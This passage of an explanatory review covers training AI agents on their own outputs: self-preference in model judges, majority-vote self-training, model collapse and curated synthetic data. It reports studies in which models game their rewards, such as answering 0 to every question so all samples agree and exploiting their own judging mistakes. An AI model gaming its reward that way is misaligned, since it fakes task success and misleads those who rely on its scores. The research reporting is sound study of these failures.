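|---|---|---|
| No shared misconception (80%) | 50% | 70% |
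| Shared misconception (20%) | 50% | 30% |
| All | 50% | 62% |

If the agent and its copy both wrongly treat nine minutes as enough time to change stations in Paris, the copy will favor itineraries with that connection. Training on the answers it chooses would raise the overall score but also strengthen the misconception, and the next agent would suggest those itineraries more often.

The extreme case is a judge that rewards whatever the model already considers likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. Putting $r = \log \pi_t$ into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current model $\pi_t$ as the starting point, gives

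$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If an answer starts at 60% and its only alternative at 40%, it rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right, because the model then gives it more consistently, but training also reinforces that answer when it is wrong. Using a majority vote among the model's own answers as the reward has the same limitation.

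Models seem to have trouble finding their own reasoning errors. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Huang and colleagues in which models without outside feedback couldn't reliably correct their reasoning and often did worse after revising it. Zhang and colleagues also review work in which models failed to fix errors even when told exactly where the errors were. So a model that can check an answer can't necessarily repair it, and the loop needs both abilities for the agent to learn from revisions.

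When Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge, it did well above chance even on faults that it couldn't repair unaided, which suggests that checking is sometimes easier than repairing. But it was weakest on these faults, where the agent most needed help.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from others. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers higher when they are in fact better, so researchers compare the judge's choices with people's choices or with known correct answers.

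In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared language models' judgments of chatbot answers with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the first version of Claude favoured its own by about 25%. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and both GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues thought the data were too limited to establish a bias. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on more than 80% of clear preferences, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

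In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing better, their self-preference grew in proportion. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, so removing the author's name from an answer wouldn't eliminate it.

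Later in 2024 Koki Wataoka and colleagues found another explanation. Judges gave higher ratings than people did to text to which the judge assigned high probability, whether or not the judge had written it. Training on such ratings would resemble a milder form of the log-probability reward described above. A fresh copy of the agent would have the same bias even with no record of the answer, because its weights would assign the same text high probability.

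On tasks with checkable answers, some self-preference is justified. In a 2025 study of maths, factual questions and code, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that stronger models favoured their own answers more often, but mostly when those answers were better. When stronger models were wrong, though, they tended to favour their own answers more strongly than weaker models did. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this harmful preference.

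### Independent judges and human labels

Developers often sample several judgements from one model and average them. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes this method, and Yuan and colleagues used it with three samples. Averaging makes the score less random, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every judgement.

Judges from different companies should share fewer biases. In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues replaced one large judge with a panel of three smaller models from different families. In their tests, the panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, showed less bias towards its members' model families and cost less than a seventh as much. For example, a panel of other companies' models would be a better judge of an agent built on Claude than three more copies of Claude.

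Different models make many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel of different models therefore gives less protection against mistakes than its size suggests, and that protection may shrink as models improve.

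Human labels can reveal errors that the whole panel shares, provided that the labellers can see them. A small set of examples can improve a judge considerably, as Yuan and colleagues found with 1,630. Checking a judge repeatedly takes many labels. If it agrees with people on 80 of 100 labelled pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points. Narrowing this to ±2 points takes about 1,500 pairs. A company can buy that many every month, but a single user spending 20 seconds per comparison would need more than eight hours to label them.

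She could instead label only the cases on which independent judges disagree. If two judges disagree on one booking in ten, she has 90% less work, and at least one judge is wrong in every case she labels. But she would never see the itinerary with the nine-minute connection if both judges had approved it. She therefore also has to check some bookings chosen at random, and judge those after the trip, when she knows whether she caught the train.

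## Training on the agent's own answers: why scores rise and then fall

An agent can also train without a judge or any human labels, by rewarding answers that agree with each other. If a model solves the same maths problem 32 times, its correct solutions all end in the same number, whereas its mistakes may lead to several different ones. The most common answer is therefore often better than a single attempt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this in a training loop:

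1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, the software treats the most common final answer as correct.
3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A policy-gradient step updates the model, and the next round begins with other problems.

This majority-vote reward needs answers that software can compare. For the trip to Lyon, software could compare arrival times, but two good emails to the organisers would rarely match word for word.

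### Copying the majority

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the wrong one 60% of the time. The majority of five samples is wrong when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

$$10 \cdot 0.6^3 \cdot 0.4^2 + 5 \cdot 0.6^4 \cdot 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If the model learns to be wrong as often as that majority, and the process repeats, its error rate rises from 60% to 68%, then 81%, then 95%. If the model starts out right 60% of the time, its accuracy rises through the same figures. The table shows accuracy when 70% of questions are of the second kind.

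| Questions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right at the start (70%) | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| Usually wrong at the start (30%) | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |
| All | 54% | 57% | 63% | 68% |

Average accuracy rises by 14 points, but on 30% of the questions the model almost stops giving the right answer. More rounds would bring the average close to 70%, but no higher.

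Reinforcement learning doesn't copy the majority exactly, but it has a similar effect. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer and training uses a KL penalty for moving away from the current model, the best policy has a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a probability of 60% rises to 80%, 92% and then 97% over three updates. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the probability approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. Both proofs also apply when the majority answer is wrong.

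He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of 25 maths problems separately, rewarding it for confidence in its own solution. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

The arithmetic above treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. When He and colleagues trained the model, again one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest reward mostly went to wrong solutions, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

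Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They calculated how the same batch of questions would change a model's weights under majority-vote rewards and under rewards for correct answers. In all five models they tested, the two changes pointed in the same direction on average, after correcting for sampling noise. For one model, they looked at 76 questions on which the majority was wrong and estimated that the vote-based update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

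A question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. If 100 questions each push the weights by one unit in the same direction, the total is 100 units. If they push in unrelated directions, the total is only about 10, because most of the pushes cancel. Unrelated errors therefore matter less as the batch grows.

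Wilson and colleagues checked this by changing some of the correct rewards to wrong ones. The average update kept its direction when they changed 20% at random. But when they chose which 20% to change by the length of the answer, the cosine between the average update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At 31%, the cosine was slightly negative, so training would have made the model worse. The errors from majority votes resembled the random ones.

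Practice on other trips may correct a personal agent's isolated mistake, such as misjudging one change of stations in Paris. But if the agent underestimates how long every change takes, its errors all go in the same direction, and voting reinforces them.

Wilson and colleagues followed their training runs for only 20 steps, and training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. It raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples on a standard maths test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would. Cancellation can therefore explain the early gains, but it gives little reason to expect them to continue over hundreds of steps.

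### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for much longer. On two sets of competition problems, majority-vote training reached about the same peak as training on correct answers. It roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on held-out tests. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers continued to improve the model.

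The agreement reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had started writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. Giving the same answer every time earns the maximum reward because all the samples agree, and it is easier than solving the problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a smaller model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses received full reward. Once a model answers 0 to everything, its errors are correlated, so a larger batch can't cancel them out.

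He et al. tried to prevent the fall by adjusting the training settings. They tested five rewards based on the model's own outputs, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination of settings lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding the model's average certainty about each token led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

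The number of problems mattered more. Accuracy had collapsed after 600 steps of training on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. The model even improved on other tests after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Training on a few dozen of one user's tasks might therefore be fairly safe for her agent's general ability, though it could still entrench errors on those tasks. An agent that receives new tasks every day is closer to the large-dataset case, in which accuracy collapsed.

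Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough, because the peak came at nearly the same step on every test.
- They took the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the fall considerably.

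The second remedy removes the incentive to give the same answer to everything, because the model can no longer change the labels. It may also slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a fixed model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced much less of the useful update.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses votes on rephrased versions of each question. In its experiments, the accuracy of these votes stayed stable while that of ordinary majority votes fell sharply. However, a model that answers 0 to everything would also give matching answers to rephrased questions, so the method makes this shortcut harder to learn but still rewards it.

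### A fall despite correct rewards

Scores can also rise and then fall when the reward isn't based on agreement. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems and ran each program to decide its reward. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 25% of problems on the first try to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

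The main experiments used a chain of ten 20-step training campaigns, each starting from a version saved in the previous one. In the plain chains with the larger model, accuracy in an average campaign peaked at 34% and ended at 17%. About 78% of the fall typically happened in a single step, usually near the end of the campaign.

Lin first tried KL penalties, in three longer campaigns of 50 steps. With no penalty, the campaigns ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a constant penalty they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with an increasing one at 0%, 6% and 0%. According to Lin, the penalties made recovery harder because each new campaign measured them from the damaged model the previous one had left.

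Three other interventions acted at different points:

- CARE reviewed each campaign after it ended. It compared the final accuracy with the peak and decided whether to continue as before, shorten the next campaign or go back.
- Early stopping limited each campaign to about three steps more than the previous one had needed to reach its peak. The next campaign started from the best saved version.
- GRPO replaced the plain policy gradient in every update.

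The table shows average first-try accuracy after ten campaigns, with three to five chains in each cell.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| With CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| With early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with CARE | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

Early stopping and GRPO had the best averages for the larger model, while CARE worked best for the smaller one. None of the three reliably prevented scores from falling. With GRPO, the average campaign lost 16.5 points from its peak to its end, compared with 17.6 for the plain method, but less of the damage carried over to the next campaign. Combining GRPO with early stopping helped in two chains out of three. In the other chain, the model still solved about a third of the problems after nine campaigns,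 but its score fell to zero in the tenth.

These numbers are very noisy. Lin restarted training from step 50 of the long run and from step 150, where the model had supposedly collapsed. The first restart ended at 81% and the second at 0%, but their averages over the 20 steps were 27% and 24%. The highest of 20 noisy scores will also usually be above the last one, even if the model hasn't changed. The fall is probably real, since it recurred in many chains, but the 17-point gap between the peak and the end overstates it.

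The results also depend on the test. On one set of Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 25% before training to 12.3% after five plain campaigns. On another set, it scored 41.5% after those campaigns, more than a 32-billion-parameter model without this training.

Lin thinks continued training narrows the model to a few kinds of program that earned rewards early on, and weakens its broader programming ability. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't track how varied its programs were during training. Scores don't always fall when the rewards are correct, since Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving when they trained it on correct answers. The training method and settings seem to matter as well as the reward.

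### Better first answers, fewer alternatives

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found in *Progress or Regress?* that repeatedly training a model on its own data improved its benchmark scores but reduced the variety of its answers and its performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. They call this self-improvement reversal.

An invented example with two questions shows how first-try accuracy can hide the loss of variety.

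| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question A, right on the first try | 60% | 100% |
| Question B, right on the first try | 20% | 0% |
| Average on the first try | 40% | 50% |
| Average chance that at least one of five tries is right | 83% | 50% |

After training, the average first answer is better, but the model can no longer solve question B. Before training, someone who could recognise the right answer to B would have found it among five attempts about two thirds of the time.

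Something similar could happen to an agent that always proposes its most popular kind of itinerary. Most users would get a better first suggestion, but a user who needs an unusual route might ask for alternatives and get the same trip five times. To detect this, developers have to measure several attempts per task and include tasks unlike those in the training data. Training on generated text can also make a model lose rare cases, even without rewards.

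### Variants that make different mistakes

One way to preserve variety is to train several variants instead of one model. Suppose three copies of a model all give the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a vote over many of their answers, the wrong answer wins. If three variants are instead trained, each still right 40% of the time, but the wrong answer is different for each variant, then the right answer gets 40% of the votes and each wrong answer gets only 20%, so the right answer wins.

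Subramaniam and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, train several copies of one base model to play different roles in a debate. The copies answer a question, read each other's answers and debate them, and a majority vote then decides which answer counts as correct. Some copies train as generators, each on whichever of its own first answers matched the vote. Others train as critics, which improve answers during the debate. Because the copies learn from different data, they can develop different approaches. The trained models then debate new questions together. Repeating the procedure for several rounds improved the results further.

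The variants still depend on a majority vote, so a mistake they all inherited from the base model can win the vote and enter every variant's training data. The method also needs several models at once, for both training and use. That would be expensive for one traveller, though a company could spread the cost across its users.

### How much outside checking is enough?

In self-play, a model invents the problems it solves, so it needs a way to tell whether its solutions are right. The systems that He and colleagues describe do this in different ways. In R-Zero, one model is rewarded for inventing questions on which a second model's answers disagree about half the time, and the second model learns from the majority answer. This should produce questions of the right difficulty, but answers can also disagree because a question is ambiguous, and the majority answer would then be arbitrary.

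Absolute Zero uses programming tasks instead and runs the code to find the correct result. AlphaProof uses a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. Such checks don't become less accurate as the model improves, so He and colleagues expect them to support much longer training than the model's own confidence can. Lin's experiments suggest that these checks may not be enough without a stable training method.

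A model may be able to do the checking itself if the task is simple enough. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 26 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 7 + 5). The model proposed solutions and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether each was right. After about 200 steps its judgements became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own judging mistakes, but they then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The result may not carry over to tasks that are harder to check than arithmetic.

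Most checks on a personal agent's work cover only part of what the user wants. Wilson and colleagues' experiments suggest that the pattern of a check's mistakes matters more than their number. If a checking program rejects good trips at random because the booking site sometimes fails to respond, the agent should still improve, only more slowly. But a program that checks the price and not the distance always gives full reward to cheap hotels 40 minutes from the venue, so more training makes the agent better at finding them.

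## Model collapse: training each generation on the last one's output

Model collapse can happen even without a reward to exploit. If each generation learns only to imitate the previous one's text, chance errors in that text carry over, and rare cases gradually disappear. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, partly because some experiments discard the old data after each round and others keep it.

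### A die and a bell curve

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, illustrate the problem with a fair die. Roll it ten times, then make a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls. The chance that a given face never came up is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.16.$$

If no 2 came up, the new die gives a 2 a probability of zero, and so does every die made from its rolls. On average, the first ten rolls miss about one of the six faces.

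Variety shrinks at a steady average rate. For a fair die, the chance that two rolls show different faces is 83%. If each new die's probabilities match the face frequencies in $n$ rolls of the last one, this chance is multiplied by $1-1/n$ per round on average. With ten rolls per round, it falls to an average of 29% after ten rounds and 10% after twenty, and eventually only one face is left.

A bell curve loses its spread at the same rate. Suppose a model draws $n$ samples from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean $\bar{x}$. Measured from the true centre, that average would be $\sigma^2$. But $\bar{x}$ follows the samples, and its expected squared distance from the true centre is $\sigma^2/n$, so

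$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2.$$

After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^t\sigma^2$. With 100 samples per round, about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

The missing 63% of the variance becomes error in the position of the curve's centre. For example, suppose an agent proposes train departure times centred on 9:00 with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and each version copies 100 of the last version's proposals. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation has fallen to about 36 minutes and the centre is typically about 48 minutes away from 9:00, even though nobody asked for earlier or later trains.

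Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the shrinkage on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and the typical product falls even if the average factor is 1. For example, factors of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but applying both leaves 0.75 of the original variance.

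### Three sources of error and a test on Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over the generations:

- Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, as with the die.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the model can't represent the data, for example when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks.
- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, which may not find the best weights even with unlimited data.

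They also distinguish two stages. In early collapse, the model loses rare cases, and average scores can easily hide this loss. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and is usually much less varied.

For their language-model experiment, they used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, then used it to generate the 64 tokens following each 64-token block. They trained the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. They ran each experiment five times and published sample outputs up to generation 9.

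They measured perplexity on the real test text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read the chart in an earlier version of the paper as showing perplexity levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Starting from 34, that would be a rise to roughly 38 to 51, still far below 115. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, the loss in performance was minor.

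The sample outputs look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model kept writing about churches, but generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the text that the first model gave a high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced. Penalising repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

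Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which may have worsened the collapse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unlikely phrases had less chance of reaching the next generation.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't usually delete their old data. They compared replacement, where each generation trains only on the previous one's output, with accumulation, where each generation trains on the original data and the output of all previous generations.

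Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs using $T$ examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

Each model then labels the same inputs for its successor, and new noise enters. Under replacement the successor learns from the noisy labels alone, so every round adds another $E_1$. Under accumulation, the labels from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the data when they arrive. Their noise shifts the model by $1/i$ as much, which contributes $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. After $n$ rounds,

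$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third scheme that discards the old data but generates a larger new set each round. The table gives the error as a multiple of $E_1$.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
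|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Larger training sets slow the growth of the error but don't stop it. The original data keeps the error bounded, even though it makes up only 1% of the total after 100 rounds.

Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, strengthened such results for regression and bell curves and concluded that collapse happens unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data is kept. In the bell-curve example, using 100 samples in the first round, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and so on would leave about 95% of the variance after 100 rounds, compared with 37% if every round used 100.

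Gerstgrasser and colleagues had begun with experiments, training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. The table shows perplexities calculated from their published losses. The second row uses a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulated data | Fourth, replaced data | Tenth, replaced data |
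|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, low temperature | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not tested |

Replacing the earlier data with generated stories made every model worse, and low-temperature stories made them much worse. An agent normally writes its most likely answer, so its logs probably resemble the low-temperature text. When the generated stories were added to the earlier data instead, the models improved slightly. But they also trained for more steps, so the improvement doesn't show that they learned anything new from the generated stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data in this test was also synthetic.

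Accumulation protected rare details less well. In a test on pictures of faces, the image model still generated varied faces, but fewer of them had accessories such as glasses, and the model's error rose slowly.

### Does 1% of synthetic data matter?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that as little as 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also studied linear regression, but with a fixed share $s$ of examples from a source that follows a slightly wrong rule. If $c^2$ measures how wrong the rule is, and there are many more examples $n$ than inputs $d$, the error is roughly

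$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + s^2c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so "collapse" here means that the error stops falling as data is added. This is very different from a model producing text about jackrabbits. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error, which equals the ordinary error when the developers have 10,000 examples per input. A 10% share adds 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 100 examples per input, and a 50% share adds 0.25, which equals it at four.

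The two regression results are compatible. Under accumulation, the error after 100 rounds is 1.6 times $E_1$. If people had labelled all those examples, the error would have fallen to a hundredth of $E_1$. So accumulating synthetic data keeps the error from growing without limit, but brings almost none of the improvement that the same amount of human data would have brought.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained language models on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau eventually but didn't observe this. In their analysis, giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because with enough real data the best weight approaches zero.

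Much of the remaining dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern average error, others the loss of rare cases or variety, and one a change in how much extra data helps. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

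Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that future models trained on the web are unlikely to fail catastrophically but will lose some rare cases. Schaeffer and one of those colleagues, Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so they aren't neutral. It still helps to distinguish catastrophic failure from the loss of rare cases, because a developer who tracks only average error would miss the second, which they consider most likely.

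### What selection adds

The results so far assume that the next model imitates all of the previous model's outputs. In practice, someone usually selects the outputs first, which adds information the model didn't have. *Beyond Model Collapse*, by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, argues that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification.

Suppose a share $p$ of an agent's bookings are good. A checker accepts a good booking with probability $a$ and a bad one with probability $b$, and the next model imitates the accepted ones. The new share $p'$ satisfies

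$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the share of good bookings rises from 80% to 92% and then 97%. The checker makes many mistakes, but the share rises as long as it accepts good bookings more often than bad ones.

A checker that tests only the price won't remove bookings for hotels too far from the venue. If 10% of the bookings are over budget and another 10% are for distant hotels, removing the over-budget ones raises the share of distant hotels to about 11%.

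A user who picks her favourite from several drafts is selecting by taste. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this for image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Some datasets contain only the pictures that users picked. In their model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

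$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}},$$

where $r$ is her reward. For two outputs this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model imitates only the outputs that users picked. When $K$ is very large, one round changes the probabilities to

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}.$$

After $t$ rounds, the model equals the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/t$. Plain imitation therefore has the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty that weakens every round, even though there is no reward model and the training data leaves out the outputs that users rejected.

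Suppose an agent always shows its user two drafts, and when one is short and the other long, she picks the short one 73% of the time. If the agent starts with equal numbers of both and each new version imitates the drafts she picked, the share of short drafts rises to 62%, 72% and 82% in the first three rounds, and to 99.7% after ten. She preferred the long draft about a quarter of the time when she had the choice, but the agent has almost stopped offering it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without other data, the model eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward.

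One test of this used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the model eventually generated almost nothing else. Another reward favoured pictures that a classifier recognised with confidence. It didn't target any class, but the numbers of pictures in each class still became unequal, presumably because some classes are easier to recognise. When two thirds of the training weight went to real pictures, the numbers stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

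Real data helps less when someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studied deliberately misleading choices and found that adding a limited amount of real data failed to defend the model. Users' preferences can also change as the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses this case and identifies drifting preferences as a risk alongside the loss of variety. A user who sees only short drafts may come to expect them, and her choices would then seem to confirm that the agent was right to keep them short.

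### An agent retrained on its own logs

A personal agent's logs differ from these experiments in several ways, and not all of the differences are reassuring.

Sampling error is much larger for a personal agent than for a model trained on the public web. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in the die-like model, the time to total collapse is proportional to the number of samples, so collapse would be imperceptibly slow with a dataset the size of the public web. An agent that handles 30 tasks a day has only 30 samples per day. If it imitated only the previous day's proposals, it would lose half of its variance in about 20 days.

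Most logs, however, also contain data that the agent didn't generate, such as the user's requests, her edits, and search results with real train times. If she cuts the agent's draft of an email in half before sending it, the result is partly her work, but if she sends the draft unread, it is still the agent's text, even though the log records it as accepted. Developers who count every accepted answer as human data would therefore overestimate how much human data they have.

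The developer decides whether to keep old data. A nightly adapter like Kongsilp's, trained on the day's accepted attempts, is closer to replacement than to accumulation, although its frozen base model preserves general knowledge. Keeping the old logs would reduce the risk of collapse but would be worse for privacy, and a user may want to delete them. Collapse can also happen without changing the weights. Druck and Smith found a similar narrowing when models only retrieved articles they had written themselves.

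The share of fresh human data that an agent needs depends on how much error is acceptable. Suppose each version estimates when its user likes to leave from $m$ records. A share $h$ are new observations of her own choices, and the previous version generated the rest. If the previous version's expected squared error is $V_t$, the next one's is

$$V_{t+1} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m} + (1-h)^2V_t.$$

It settles at $\sigma^2/m$ divided by $1-(1-h)^2$. The table gives this as a multiple of the error with human data alone.

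| Share of fresh human data | Long-run error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0% | grows without limit |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, claims that even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. The table supports this, since 1% puts a limit on the error, but that limit is 50 times as high as with human data alone. Reducing the share of human data from 100% to 50% raises the limit by only a third.

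Human data is usually scarcer than generated data, so developers may prefer to ask how much generated data to add to it. If each round has equal amounts of both, the same kind of calculation gives the lowest error when the human half gets 62% of the weight. The error is then 38% lower than when training on that round's human data alone, because the previous version carries information from earlier rounds. *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse*, a 2025 analysis of how to balance the two kinds of data, takes its title from this weight, which is the inverse of the golden ratio.

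Research from 2025 and 2026 doesn't support a single percentage of human data for every agent. Accumulating data across generations can keep the average error bounded even as the human share approaches zero. But when users choose between two outputs, Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee that the model stays close to its reference data requires more than half of the training weight to be on that data. The threshold rises to more than 75% when users choose among four. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The reference data can also be saved outputs from the original model, which would keep the agent stable but teach it nothing new about its user.

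Making about half of the training data fresh human data is a cautious starting point for a personal agent, but nobody seems to have tested that proportion on one. The calculation also assumes that the human data is representative and that the user's taste doesn't change.

For rare cases, the number of human records matters more than their percentage of the training data. If one trip in 200 involves a wheelchair, a batch of 50 new human records has a 78% chance of containing no such trip, even if the batch makes up half of the training data. The developer would have to keep the earlier records of those trips. Old records of ordinary preferences are less useful, because a user who used to like early trains may want later ones after she has a baby.

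## Subliminal learning: traits that pass between copies through unrelated data

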